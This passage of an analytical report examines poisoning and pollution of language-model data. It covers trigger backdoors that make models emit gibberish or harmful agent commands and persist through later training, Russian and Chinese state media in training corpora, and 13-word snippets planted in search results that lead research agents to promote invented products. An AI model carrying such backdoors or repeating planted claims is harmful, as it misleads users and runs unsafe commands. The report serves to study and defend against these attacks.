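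Alber and colleagues proposed checking what a model writes instead of trying to find the planted text. Their software compares medical statements in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and flags any statement the graph doesn't support. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of harmful output, and about four in five of its warnings were correct. Harmful statements should be rarer in everyday use than in a test designed to produce them, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

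This method works on any model and catches an error whether it came from a polluter, an outdated textbook or a guess, but it requires an existing database of correct facts that software can search. Medicine has such databases. Nothing similar exists for most political events or for the water supply of a small port.

### Making a model worse in general

The founders of Poison Fountain want to damage models across the board, and here the size of the training corpus protects the developer. Suppose a corpus contains 10 trillion tokens and a polluter wants 1% of it:

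$$0.01 \times 10^{13} = 10^{11}.$$

That is 100 billion tokens, or about 60 million documents as long as those Souly and colleagues planted. The table compares this with the amounts in the experiments. Every row except the first assumes that poison must remain a fixed share of the corpus as the corpus grows, which may overstate what an attacker would need.

| Effect | Poison rate | Tokens in a 10-trillion-token corpus |
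|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | 420,000 |
| Medical errors, or a small shift in preference | 0.001% | 100 million |
| A harmful command after a trigger | 0.1% | 10 billion |
| General damage, for illustration | 1% | 100 billion |

The Pravda network publishes an estimated 3.6 million articles a year, or 1.8 billion tokens if they average 500 each. At that pace, it would need about 55 years to supply 1% of the corpus, even if every copy survived deduplication. It could produce the 100 million tokens in the second row in about three weeks. Comments would be an impractical way to cause general damage. If each held 50 tokens and 0.13% of attempts succeeded, a polluter would have to target about 1.5 trillion pages, roughly six times the number of documents in all 104 crawls from which Dolma 3 was built.

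Even 1% might do little harm. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, extended a standard formula that predicts a model's training loss (its average error in predicting text) from the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$. They added a measure of data quality, $Q$, which in the simplest case is the share of uncorrupted text:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}} + E.$$

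The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Under the formula, a corrupted dataset behaves like a smaller clean one. The theory behind it implies that corrupting 1% of the data is like removing between 1% and 4% of it, depending on the kind of noise. With published values for the constants, removing 4% of 10 trillion tokens would raise the loss by about 0.001, from a total of at least 1.78, which is too small a change for users to notice.

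Subramanyam and colleagues tested random corruption in translation and English text, and found that models coped well with moderate amounts. A hostile polluter would choose text that does more harm than random noise. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, moved a little closer to that case. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that contained either gibberish or unexpected switches into French, and then measured perplexity on clean text. With $\varepsilon$ for the poison rate, the damage roughly followed a power law:

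$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^{a}.$$

The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the harm shrinks as the dose falls. Cutting the poison from 1% to 0.001% would reduce the harm a thousandfold if $a$ were 1, about 32,000-fold if it were 1.5, and a millionfold if it were 2.

The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. By a simple argument, the exponent should be 2 for a fully trained model. The loss on clean text is shaped like a bowl, with the fully trained model at the bottom. A little poison pushes the weights away from the bottom by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Because the bowl is flat there, the loss rises with the square of that distance, and so with $\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues explain the difference by noting that real models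 stop training before they reach the bottom. Rare patterns are the slowest to learn, and a small amount of poison affects them most because there is little clean text to outweigh it. They proved that this produces fractional exponents in a simplified mathematical model, but it is still a hypothesis for language models.

They also warn that the law may not hold at very low poison rates, the rates a polluter could reach. Each piece of their poison included a trigger, so the models may have learned to separate the gibberish from ordinary writing. Junk without a trigger could do more damage.

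A polluter could supply a much larger share of the training data in a language with little text online. If a corpus held only a billion tokens in some language, 1% of that would be 10 million tokens, or 20,000 articles of 500 tokens each, which a propaganda network could publish in days. Graf and colleagues raise the same concern. The model might get noticeably worse in such a language while its average score across all languages hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss it.

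### Whether later training removes the poison

After pretraining, models go through several more stages of training, on data that developers control much more closely. Some evidence suggests that this clean training removes planted behaviour. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, instruction tuning removed 86% of the shift in preference at the higher poison rate. After planting their language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier training, but they had too few runs to explain why.

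Hu and colleagues found the opposite. They trained their poisoned models on clean data in three stages: instruction tuning, training on preferred answers, and practice on automatically marked command-line tasks. With the more effective trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest agent was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The backdoor had hardly shown in the base model, which could not yet act as an agent. Once instruction tuning had taught the model to use commands, it could also produce the harmful one.

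A likely reason for the difference is that clean training corrects only the behavior it covers. Instruction tuning gives a model a lot of practice answering ordinary questions, and a planted preference affects those answers. If a trigger never appears in the clean data, the model gets no practice ignoring it. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts, while Hu and colleagues used a large and varied set of documents, which may have had a more lasting effect.

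Earlier research does not settle how well backdoors survive later training. Souly and colleagues cite one study in which gibberish backdoors survived it in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and another in which backdoors persisted more strongly in larger models, although the researchers in that study planted them after pretraining. Many developers also end pretraining with a stage focused on high-quality text. Hu and colleagues did not include such a stage, and they say its effect on poison is unknown.

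A developer therefore cannot count on later training to remove a backdoor, and ordinary testing is unlikely to find one. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, against 58.3% for the clean model. The researchers recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, limiting what the agent can reach and asking a person to approve risky actions. These precautions work even if nobody knows the trigger, but they do not help with a false statement in a chatbot's answer, which the reader still has to check against another source.

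## What audits have found in real training data and models

Audits examine training collections and models that people already use, whereas in the poisoning experiments researchers prepared the training data themselves. An audit may find the Ostrey page in a training collection. It may also find that a model has memorised the page, if the model is given the first sentence and writes out the rest. The page has changed the model's behaviour only if an official who asks about Ostrey's water gets a different answer because of it. Evidence of one kind does not guarantee the others. Models memorise only a small part of what they train on, and a model may complete a false article word for word yet answer questions about its subject correctly.

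Auditors have found the Pravda network's pages in an archive that developers use, but have not shown that any model memorised those pages or answers differently because of them. There is much better evidence that Chinese state media, which the government produces mainly for people in China, has changed how models answer.

### Pravda in Common Crawl

DFRLab's audit found that Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software had probably begun to rate the site as more valuable. Links from Wikipedia and commentary sites may have contributed. The site was still adding pages much faster than Common Crawl was archiving them.

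The 40,000 articles probably accumulated over several releases. Even if all of them had been in a single release of about two billion pages, they would have made up 0.002% of it. At 500 tokens each, they come to 20 million tokens before any filtering, or 0.0002% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. But the count covers only the English-language site.

DFRLab predicts that this concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A count of archived pages is not enough evidence for so firm a prediction. English-language reporting on the war in Ukraine is plentiful, so 40,000 more pages may make little difference to what a model learns about it. The prediction is more plausible for data voids, which are subjects with little other coverage. For a story as obscure as the one about the invented Danish instructor in Kryvyi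 Rih, the network's pages could be most of what a crawler finds.

### What Llama could complete

DFRLab also looked for propaganda in a trained model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. They chose a base model because an assistant such as ChatGPT might comment on the article or refuse instead of continuing it.

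One test used a January 2023 RT article that promoted a Kremlin falsehood about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Llama continued the article almost word for word. That much matching text is unlikely to occur by chance, so it is strong evidence that Meta had trained Llama on the article.

It is less clear where Meta got the text. DFRLab points out that Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023, and suggests that this repetition explains the memorisation. But Meta removes duplicates before training, which should have eliminated most of the 17 copies. Many websites republish RT's work, and slightly different versions on those sites may have survived. The test also doesn't show how Llama would answer a question about the laboratories. Meta may also have trained it on many articles that debunk the story.

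In 2023, Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from RRN, a news site run by the Russian campaign Doppelgänger. DFRLab could not get Meta's Llama to reproduce any of them and took this as a sign that Meta had not used them. However, Llama may have trained on the pages without memorising them.

The explanation is simpler for the Chinese network Glassbridge, because Common Crawl had archived its pages without their text, except for press releases that customers had paid the network to carry, which appeared on ordinary pages. Llama reproduced almost verbatim a release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, promoting a documentary about the Iraq War while Joe Biden was hosting a summit on democracy in March 2023. Llama could also give the phone numbers and web addresses of companies that had advertised through these releases. Press releases normally go to many sites at once, so Meta may have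 collected these from other sites.

DFRLab could not run a useful test on Pravda itself because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023. The network published most of its articles after that, and Common Crawl did not archive more than a few from the English-language site until much later. If Llama failed to complete a Pravda article, that would not be evidence about newer models. DFRLab used a model about two generations old because developers rarely publish base models this large.

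A newer model would not entirely solve the problem, because the network copies its articles from RT, TASS and other sources, and a model might complete a copied article after training only on the original. The network's translation errors would make better test material. A model that continued a passage by calling the French minister Catherine Colonna "the Column" would almost certainly have learned it from a Pravda site. Searching a public, filtered collection such as FineWeb for the network's domains would be easier still. It would show how many pages pass the filters, but not how they affect a model.

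### Chinese state media, from newspaper to model

China's Publicity Department, an arm of the Communist Party, writes scripts for newspapers to print. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this material into AI systems in six studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that they could link to such scripts and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They called the combined material state-coordinated media.

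For the first study, they searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training collection built from Common Crawl. Its Chinese portion has about 189 million documents. The researchers broke each document into overlapping sequences of five words. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the number of times that sequence $i$ appears in documents $A$ and $B$, the similarity of the two documents is

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

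A similarity of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two documents of equal length with no repeated sequences would reach that threshold if they shared a fifth of their five-word sequences.

By that standard, 3.1 million of the Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. The rate was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the leader or institution. Matches outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for copies of both, state-coordinated text was still 12 times as common.

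Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a developer who blocked all of those domains would still have kept the other 88%.

CulturaX is public, but companies do not disclose their commercial models' training data. The second study therefore tested for memorisation in three OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude models. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real one. The models produced a close copy for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The state phrases were less predictable by a standard statistical measure, so the result was not due to their being easier to guess. The models had very probably trained on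 these phrases, but they could have learned them from a government site, a forum or a foreign newspaper that quoted them.

### Training a model on the scripts

The third study is the only one of the six in which researchers changed a model's training data and measured the result, so it is the only direct evidence that state-coordinated text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had trained on very little Chinese, on Chinese documents. One copy received scripted news, another received unscripted news on similar topics that state-controlled newspapers had published in the same period, and a third received ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then received the same instruction tuning in English.

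The researchers asked each copy of Llama 2 with additional pretraining 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a Llama 2 without that pretraining. After 6,400 scripted articles, it judged the copy's answers more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Web pages and unscripted news also raised the score, but less than scripted news did, so the scripts had an effect beyond that of training on more Chinese text or more news from controlled newspapers. The percentage doesn't measure how large the changes were, but some were considerable. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democracy.

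The experiment does not show that 6,400 articles could slant a commercial model. During the additional pretraining, the model trained only on scripted news, and this material came last, when it tends to have the most influence. In a commercial model's pretraining, the same articles would be mixed with billions of other documents. That difference may also explain why the slant survived instruction tuning in this experiment, whereas most of the preference for one company over another disappeared in Graf and colleagues' largest models. Waight and colleagues describe their experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and acknowledge that they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training.

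### Asking the same question in two languages

The additional pretraining affected answers in Chinese most, with smaller effects in languages that share some Chinese characters, such as Japanese. This suggested a way to test whether commercial models had also learned from Chinese state media. If they had, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

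Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about Chinese politics to GPT-3.5 in both Chinese and English. They translated the answers to hide the original language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair. On average, 75.3% of them chose the one GPT-3.5 had originally written in Chinese. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the model's answers are not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

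When an AI model judged answers to a larger set of questions, it rated the answers to Chinese prompts as more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the more capable GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Better models were therefore no less prone to the slant. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

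Because the researchers chose the language of each prompt, these two studies show that language affects the answers, but not that state media is the reason. Chinese-language text might favour China because many people who write in Chinese are patriotic, much as English-language text may favour English-speaking countries. Censorship also removes criticism from the Chinese web, so a model could learn a slant even if a developer deleted every scripted article.

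Several models were also more favourable to the governments of Russia and North Korea in Chinese. This fits state influence better than patriotism, since national pride might be expected to have little effect on answers about those countries. Beijing is friendly with both governments, and its media reflect that. Still, ordinary Chinese writers may share the official view of Russia for their own reasons.

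For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models about each country's government in that language and in English, and compared the results with a ranking of press freedom. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the national language were about the same as those in English or slightly more critical.

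This result is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. Countries with little press freedom may also have less text online, for example, and models may handle their languages less well. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English, and it did not appear for questions about other countries. These checks rule out some other explanations, but not everything that tends to accompany censorship.

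Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. That conclusion is reasonable for China, where the presence of state media in training data, models' memorisation of it and an experiment all support it. It is more tentative for the other countries. The main tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers got similar results when they repeated the memorisation test and both kinds of language comparison on the newest models available at publication.

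### Influence without a campaign against AI

Nothing in these studies suggests that Chinese officials were trying to influence AI models. They wrote the scripts for newspaper readers and built the app to instruct citizens. Waight and colleagues call the influence so far "indirect and unintentional", so the slanted scripts are data pollution but not data poisoning.

According to Waight and colleagues, text seems more likely to influence a model when there is a lot of it, its wording is consistent, and it is in a language that has little other text and that few people use outside one country. Honest institutions can also meet these conditions, and the intent behind the text makes no difference to its effect on the model. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, the researchers found signs that public health agencies also influence what models write in their national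 languages.

The Chinese material also had advantages that a network of copied websites lacks. It had been accumulating for years, and other sites repeated it for their own reasons. It was also free to read, because state outlets seldom need subscription income, while many independent newspapers put their articles behind paywalls or block AI companies' crawlers. A government that wanted to influence AI models would need to change little about how it runs its media. Waight and colleagues worry that their findings give governments a reason to try.

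Direct control over a developer still appears to have a stronger effect. In the same research, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions. That comparison doesn't separate the influence of training data from whatever the company did to satisfy Chinese regulators.

### State media in small languages

The amount of state media in training data varies greatly by language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the English and multilingual versions of FineWeb, which developers use as training data, for the domains of state outlets. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, all of which had passed FineWeb's quality filters.

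"State media" here includes both editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and government-controlled outlets, such as RT. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it and estimates how much of each language's text comes from government-controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages from any state outlet | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
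|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |

For Russian the figure in the first column is only 1.0%, and for Chinese 0.2%, because those languages have so much other text. The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, but the two studies used different collections and methods. Li and colleagues counted only pages on state outlets' own sites and would have missed copies elsewhere, so their figures for small languages may also be too low.

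The percentages combine outlets controlled by different governments, so a high percentage does not mean that one government dominates. The database that Li and colleagues used reclassified the American government's international broadcasters as controlled in 2025, which puts Voice of America in the same category as RT. Some of the controlled text in a language may therefore contradict the rest. The table also does not show how models respond to this text. But if a single government's outlets supply even 5% of the text in a language, that is 5,000 times the 0.001% at which experimenters have measured shifts in a model's preferences.

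In English, the most striking figure needs some arithmetic. Li and colleagues report that controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same period:

$$0.39 \times 0.36\% \approx 0.14\%, \qquad 0.93 \times 0.19\% \approx 0.18\%.$$

Controlled outlets' share of all English pages therefore rose only slightly between the two dates. The number of their pages did increase around 2016, but their sharp rise relative to independent outlets after 2024 happened mainly because independent outlets began blocking crawlers, and the number of pages collected from them fell several-fold. Broadcasters have good reasons to protect their work, but blocking crawlers leaves developers with a larger proportion of text from governments that allow crawling, even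 if those governments publish nothing more.

Even when both sides of a conflict have state media, one side can supply much more text than the other. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English-language articles from state-controlled Russian outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian articles said that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian ones said that Russia had annexed it. FineWeb also contains a great deal of reporting on Crimea from private and foreign media, so a model trained on it would not be trained on these views in a ratio of 53 to one.

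### Whether models are getting worse in general

If polluted data were degrading models broadly, it should weaken their ability to predict ordinary text. In November 2026, OpenAI released a record of that ability going back to 2022 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki published it to help developers agree on shared safety limits, not to study pollution, but it is useful here because companies rarely disclose such figures.

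The measure is log-perplexity, the logarithm of the perplexity that Souly and colleagues used to detect gibberish. It is the same as pretraining loss, so a lower number means better prediction. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a more recent model reached about 0.76. Since $e^{0.99} \approx 2.7$ and $e^{0.76} \approx 2.1$, the uncertainty fell from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.1. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by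 about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same sample of its own computer code, which it had kept out of their training data. Propagandists cannot have planted anything in that sample, so it is a reliable basis for comparing the models. The results rule out that pollution has made OpenAI's newer models worse than its older ones at predicting code. They also make it very unlikely that pollution is causing severe damage to everything a model does.

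Nobody can rule out that pollution has done a small amount of damage, because nobody knows how well the same models would have done with cleaner data. By Subramanyam and colleagues' formula, randomly corrupting 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would raise the loss by about 0.001 at most. At their recent pace, OpenAI's models improve by that much in a little over two days, though the comparison is rough because the two losses come from different kinds of text. Progress could therefore hide the effects of far more pollution than any known group has managed to plant.

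The record is even less informative about steering. A model could adopt a false account of the war in Ukraine, contain a backdoor that is never triggered, or perform poorly in Belarusian without becoming any worse at predicting OpenAI's code, so these problems require separate tests.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a simpler explanation than bad data, arguing that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If pollution had caused the slow progress, either it must have declined in 2026, when propaganda networks were still growing, or OpenAI must have become much better at removing it.

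The way OpenAI measured the pattern may also explain part of it. The sample of code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the shape of the curve could be an artefact. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the same line of code becomes fewer, longer tokens, each is harder to predict, so the average loss per token can rise without the model getting worse. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that an artefact explains the acceleration but does not rule it out.

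Loss also doesn't measure the effects of anything done after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale, largely because of o3's later training. Damage done at that stage wouldn't show up in the loss either.

OpenAI does not disclose its training data, so its record cannot show whether the web has become worse to train on. An experiment with public data by Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, comes closer. They combined training collections from 2019 to 2025 with model designs from the same years and trained small models on each combination. They found that newer data reduced the computing power needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of about 12, while newer designs reduced it by a factor of only 3.7.

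Public training data therefore improved while propaganda and machine-written text were spreading online. But the later collections also drew on far more of the web and used much better filters, so the web's quality may still have declined, with developers staying ahead of any decline. The gains might also be smaller for large models. A test of whether the web has deteriorated would apply the same filter to crawls from 2019 and 2025, take equal amounts of text from each and train identical models on them.

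## How planted text reaches answers through live search

A web page that was never used for training can still change a chatbot's answer if the chatbot finds it during a search. Outsiders can study this route far more easily than they can study training, because they can ask a commercial chatbot the same question hundreds of times and see which pages it links to. With an open-source system, they can also alter a page before the model reads it and compare the answers.

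### From question to citation

Suppose the ministry official asks a chatbot whether Ostrey's water authority hid a cholera outbreak. The chatbot's software turns the question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a short extract called a snippet. The software may pass only the snippets to the model, or it may fetch whole pages, cut them into pieces and keep the pieces that best match the question. To find these, it converts the question and each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents a text's meaning. It usually scores each match with the similarity formula that Waight and colleagues applied to five-word sequences, with embeddings in place of word counts. The score is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing. The model then writes an answer from the selected text, usually with links to some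 of the pages.

In a data void, a planted page has an advantage at every step. It ranks high because it has few rivals. If it makes the claim the official asks about, it also matches the question closely, since the formula measures relevance rather than truth. The model receives no passage that contradicts the page, and the link in the answer makes the claim look verified. If the official asked about the capital of Australia instead, a planted page would probably rank too low for the model to receive it.

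The links in a chatbot's answer don't always show every source it drew on. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report by the British nonprofit Global Disinformation Index, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. The analysts had to infer the other sources from the text of the answers. Search results can also include pages that the model didn't read or use, according to Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, a series of audits that compare answers across languages.

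### The hot-dog championship

In February 2026, the BBC's Thomas Germain invented a hot-dog-eating title for himself to test a tip that anyone could sway chatbots by publishing a blog post. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he put an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the topic, which made it easy to dominate. For the same reason, hardly anyone would have come across the claim if Germain had not reported on his own hoax.

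This test was about as easy as possible, because no genuine page ranked journalists by their appetite for hot dogs and there was no particular reason to doubt the claim. It does not show how a planted page would fare against competing sources.

The void also closed quickly. On 25 February, a reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from the chatbot Grok that opened by calling Germain the reigning champion but also described his article as deliberately fake. One answer in an anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect once news coverage gave the search engine better pages to return.

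### Thirteen words in a sandbox

Deep-research agents are chatbots that run many searches on one question and write a long report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these searches often lead back to the same few pages. A false claim on one of those pages may therefore compete with fewer sources than the number of searches suggests. The three Cornell researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and brunch, to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from platforms where anyone can post, especially Reddit. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube page for 11 different questions that compared products.

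For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that came up most often. Whenever the search engine returned it, their software added about 13 words to its snippet before the agent received it. The words promoted a product or business that did not exist. Nothing changed on the live web, and if the search engine did not return the page, the agent received no planted text. The overall success rate is therefore

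$$P(\text{mentioned}) = P(\text{returned}) \times P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{returned}).$$

| Agent | Planted text returned | Invented name mentioned, if returned | Invented name mentioned, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

After the agent had received the planted text, 38–51% of its reports mentioned the invented name. The paper's abstract wrongly describes these figures as the share of reports that cited the text. Across all runs, the attack succeeded 22–37% of the time, which is still high for a 13-word text.

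The experiment also assumed that the planted words would always appear in the snippet. A real search engine picks a couple of dozen words from a thread that may contain thousands, so it could easily leave out the planted ones. A second experiment avoided this problem by giving the agents complete Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The invented name appeared in 18% to 31% of all runs, although the planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved.

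Results varied widely by topic. When STORM received the planted text, it always mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company but never an invented cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, the planted text never reached any of the agents, apparently because health authorities and similar sources dominated the search results. The researchers later tried 460 questions about supplements for which little authoritative evidence exists. The planted text reached the agent in 99 cases, and 46 reports (10% of the total) mentioned a compound that does not exist.

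All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, and a stronger one might be less likely to repeat a lone recommendation. The experiments also did not include moderators, who might have deleted a real comment before any search engine indexed it. The researchers did not test commercial agents because they would have had to post false recommendations for real people to read, which they considered unethical. In their comparison of citations, Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% from user-written platforms and OpenAI's Deep Research took 0.4%, so the success of a real attack of this kind might depend heavily on which company's agent a person used.

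Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested three kinds of defence, one of which was to block eight user-written platforms entirely. This stopped the attack. They write that blocking makes reports worse, though the average quality score, given by another model, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that such scores are insensitive to the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since a person cancelling a broadband contract may learn more from another customer than from the company's help page.

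Software that looks for unusual wording could barely tell planted snippets from genuine ones, and the planted ones read more smoothly. The researchers estimated that using a language model to screen every user-written source would increase an agent's model calls by 7% to 11%, but they did not measure how much planted text this would catch.

The researchers also found that a poisoned report closely resembled the clean report on the same question. They judged this against the similarity between clean reports on different questions, which naturally resemble each other less. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. Even so, a report with one extra recommendation is unlikely to look odd by any such measure.

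### Promotion for money

Companies already try to get their products into AI answers this way. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes firms that place brands on Reddit to change AI search results. The forum r/biohackers banned discussion of peptides, which some people take as supplements, because promotional posts had become overwhelming. One moderator described a thread in which someone apparently seeking advice about cholesterol posted screenshots from an app, waited for replies and then added a link to the app. The moderator believed the app's makers were responsible and deleted the thread.

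A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has 20 years of experience removing manipulated content and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. Triedman, one of the Cornell researchers, said AI companies are in effect relying on the judgement of volunteer moderators, who are under growing strain. The moderators also have no good rule to apply because, as his colleague Zhang put it, a forum can't ban people from recommending restaurants just because an AI might read their posts.

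Advertisers and propagandists use the same route but tend to choose different topics. Advertisers need questions that many customers ask, so they must compete with honest reviews and other advertisers. Propagandists who invent an event face almost no competing sources, but few people will ask about it. Promotion is also harder to refute, because "the best brunch in Austin" is a matter of opinion, while a journalist can establish that a town's water was clean.

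The trade is called generative engine optimisation. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the British think tank Demos studied it alongside Russian propaganda. Carl Miller, who worked on the study, did not accuse the firms of working for governments but warned that a state could easily use their methods. The firms have a strong incentive to find out what works because their clients can count sales. The monthly targets in the Social Design Agency's plans did not provide this kind of feedback.

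### Five audits of Russian claims

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots with 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and reported that 33% of the answers repeated them. It did not release results for each chatbot because it considered the problem systemic, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues ran their own test the following month. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, which produced 416 answers. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, five matched obscure Pravda stories and three concerned well-known falsehoods. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. All 34 were answers to the ten narrower prompts, so they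 favoured data voids over grooming as the explanation. They also complained that NewsGuard had published neither its full set of prompts nor its rules for classifying answers.

The chatbots differed widely from these averages. Nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, which must have linked to the network in roughly three of every ten answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a claim, so at least 17 of the 21 did not visibly rely on the network. In those cases, the chatbot may have found the claim on another site, learned it in training or agreed with the question.

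In July 2026, Demos published the results of a test of AI models that used 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force. One claim was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. The five models gave about 3,000 answers, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Nilsson-Julien reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the group's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the group was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim.

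Two of the models in the Demos study, GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, are small and cheap. OpenAI objected that its model had since been retired and had been available only to software developers, never in ChatGPT. That is a fair objection about what the public uses directly, but developers also build products on cheap models, and people who use those products may not know which model they run on.

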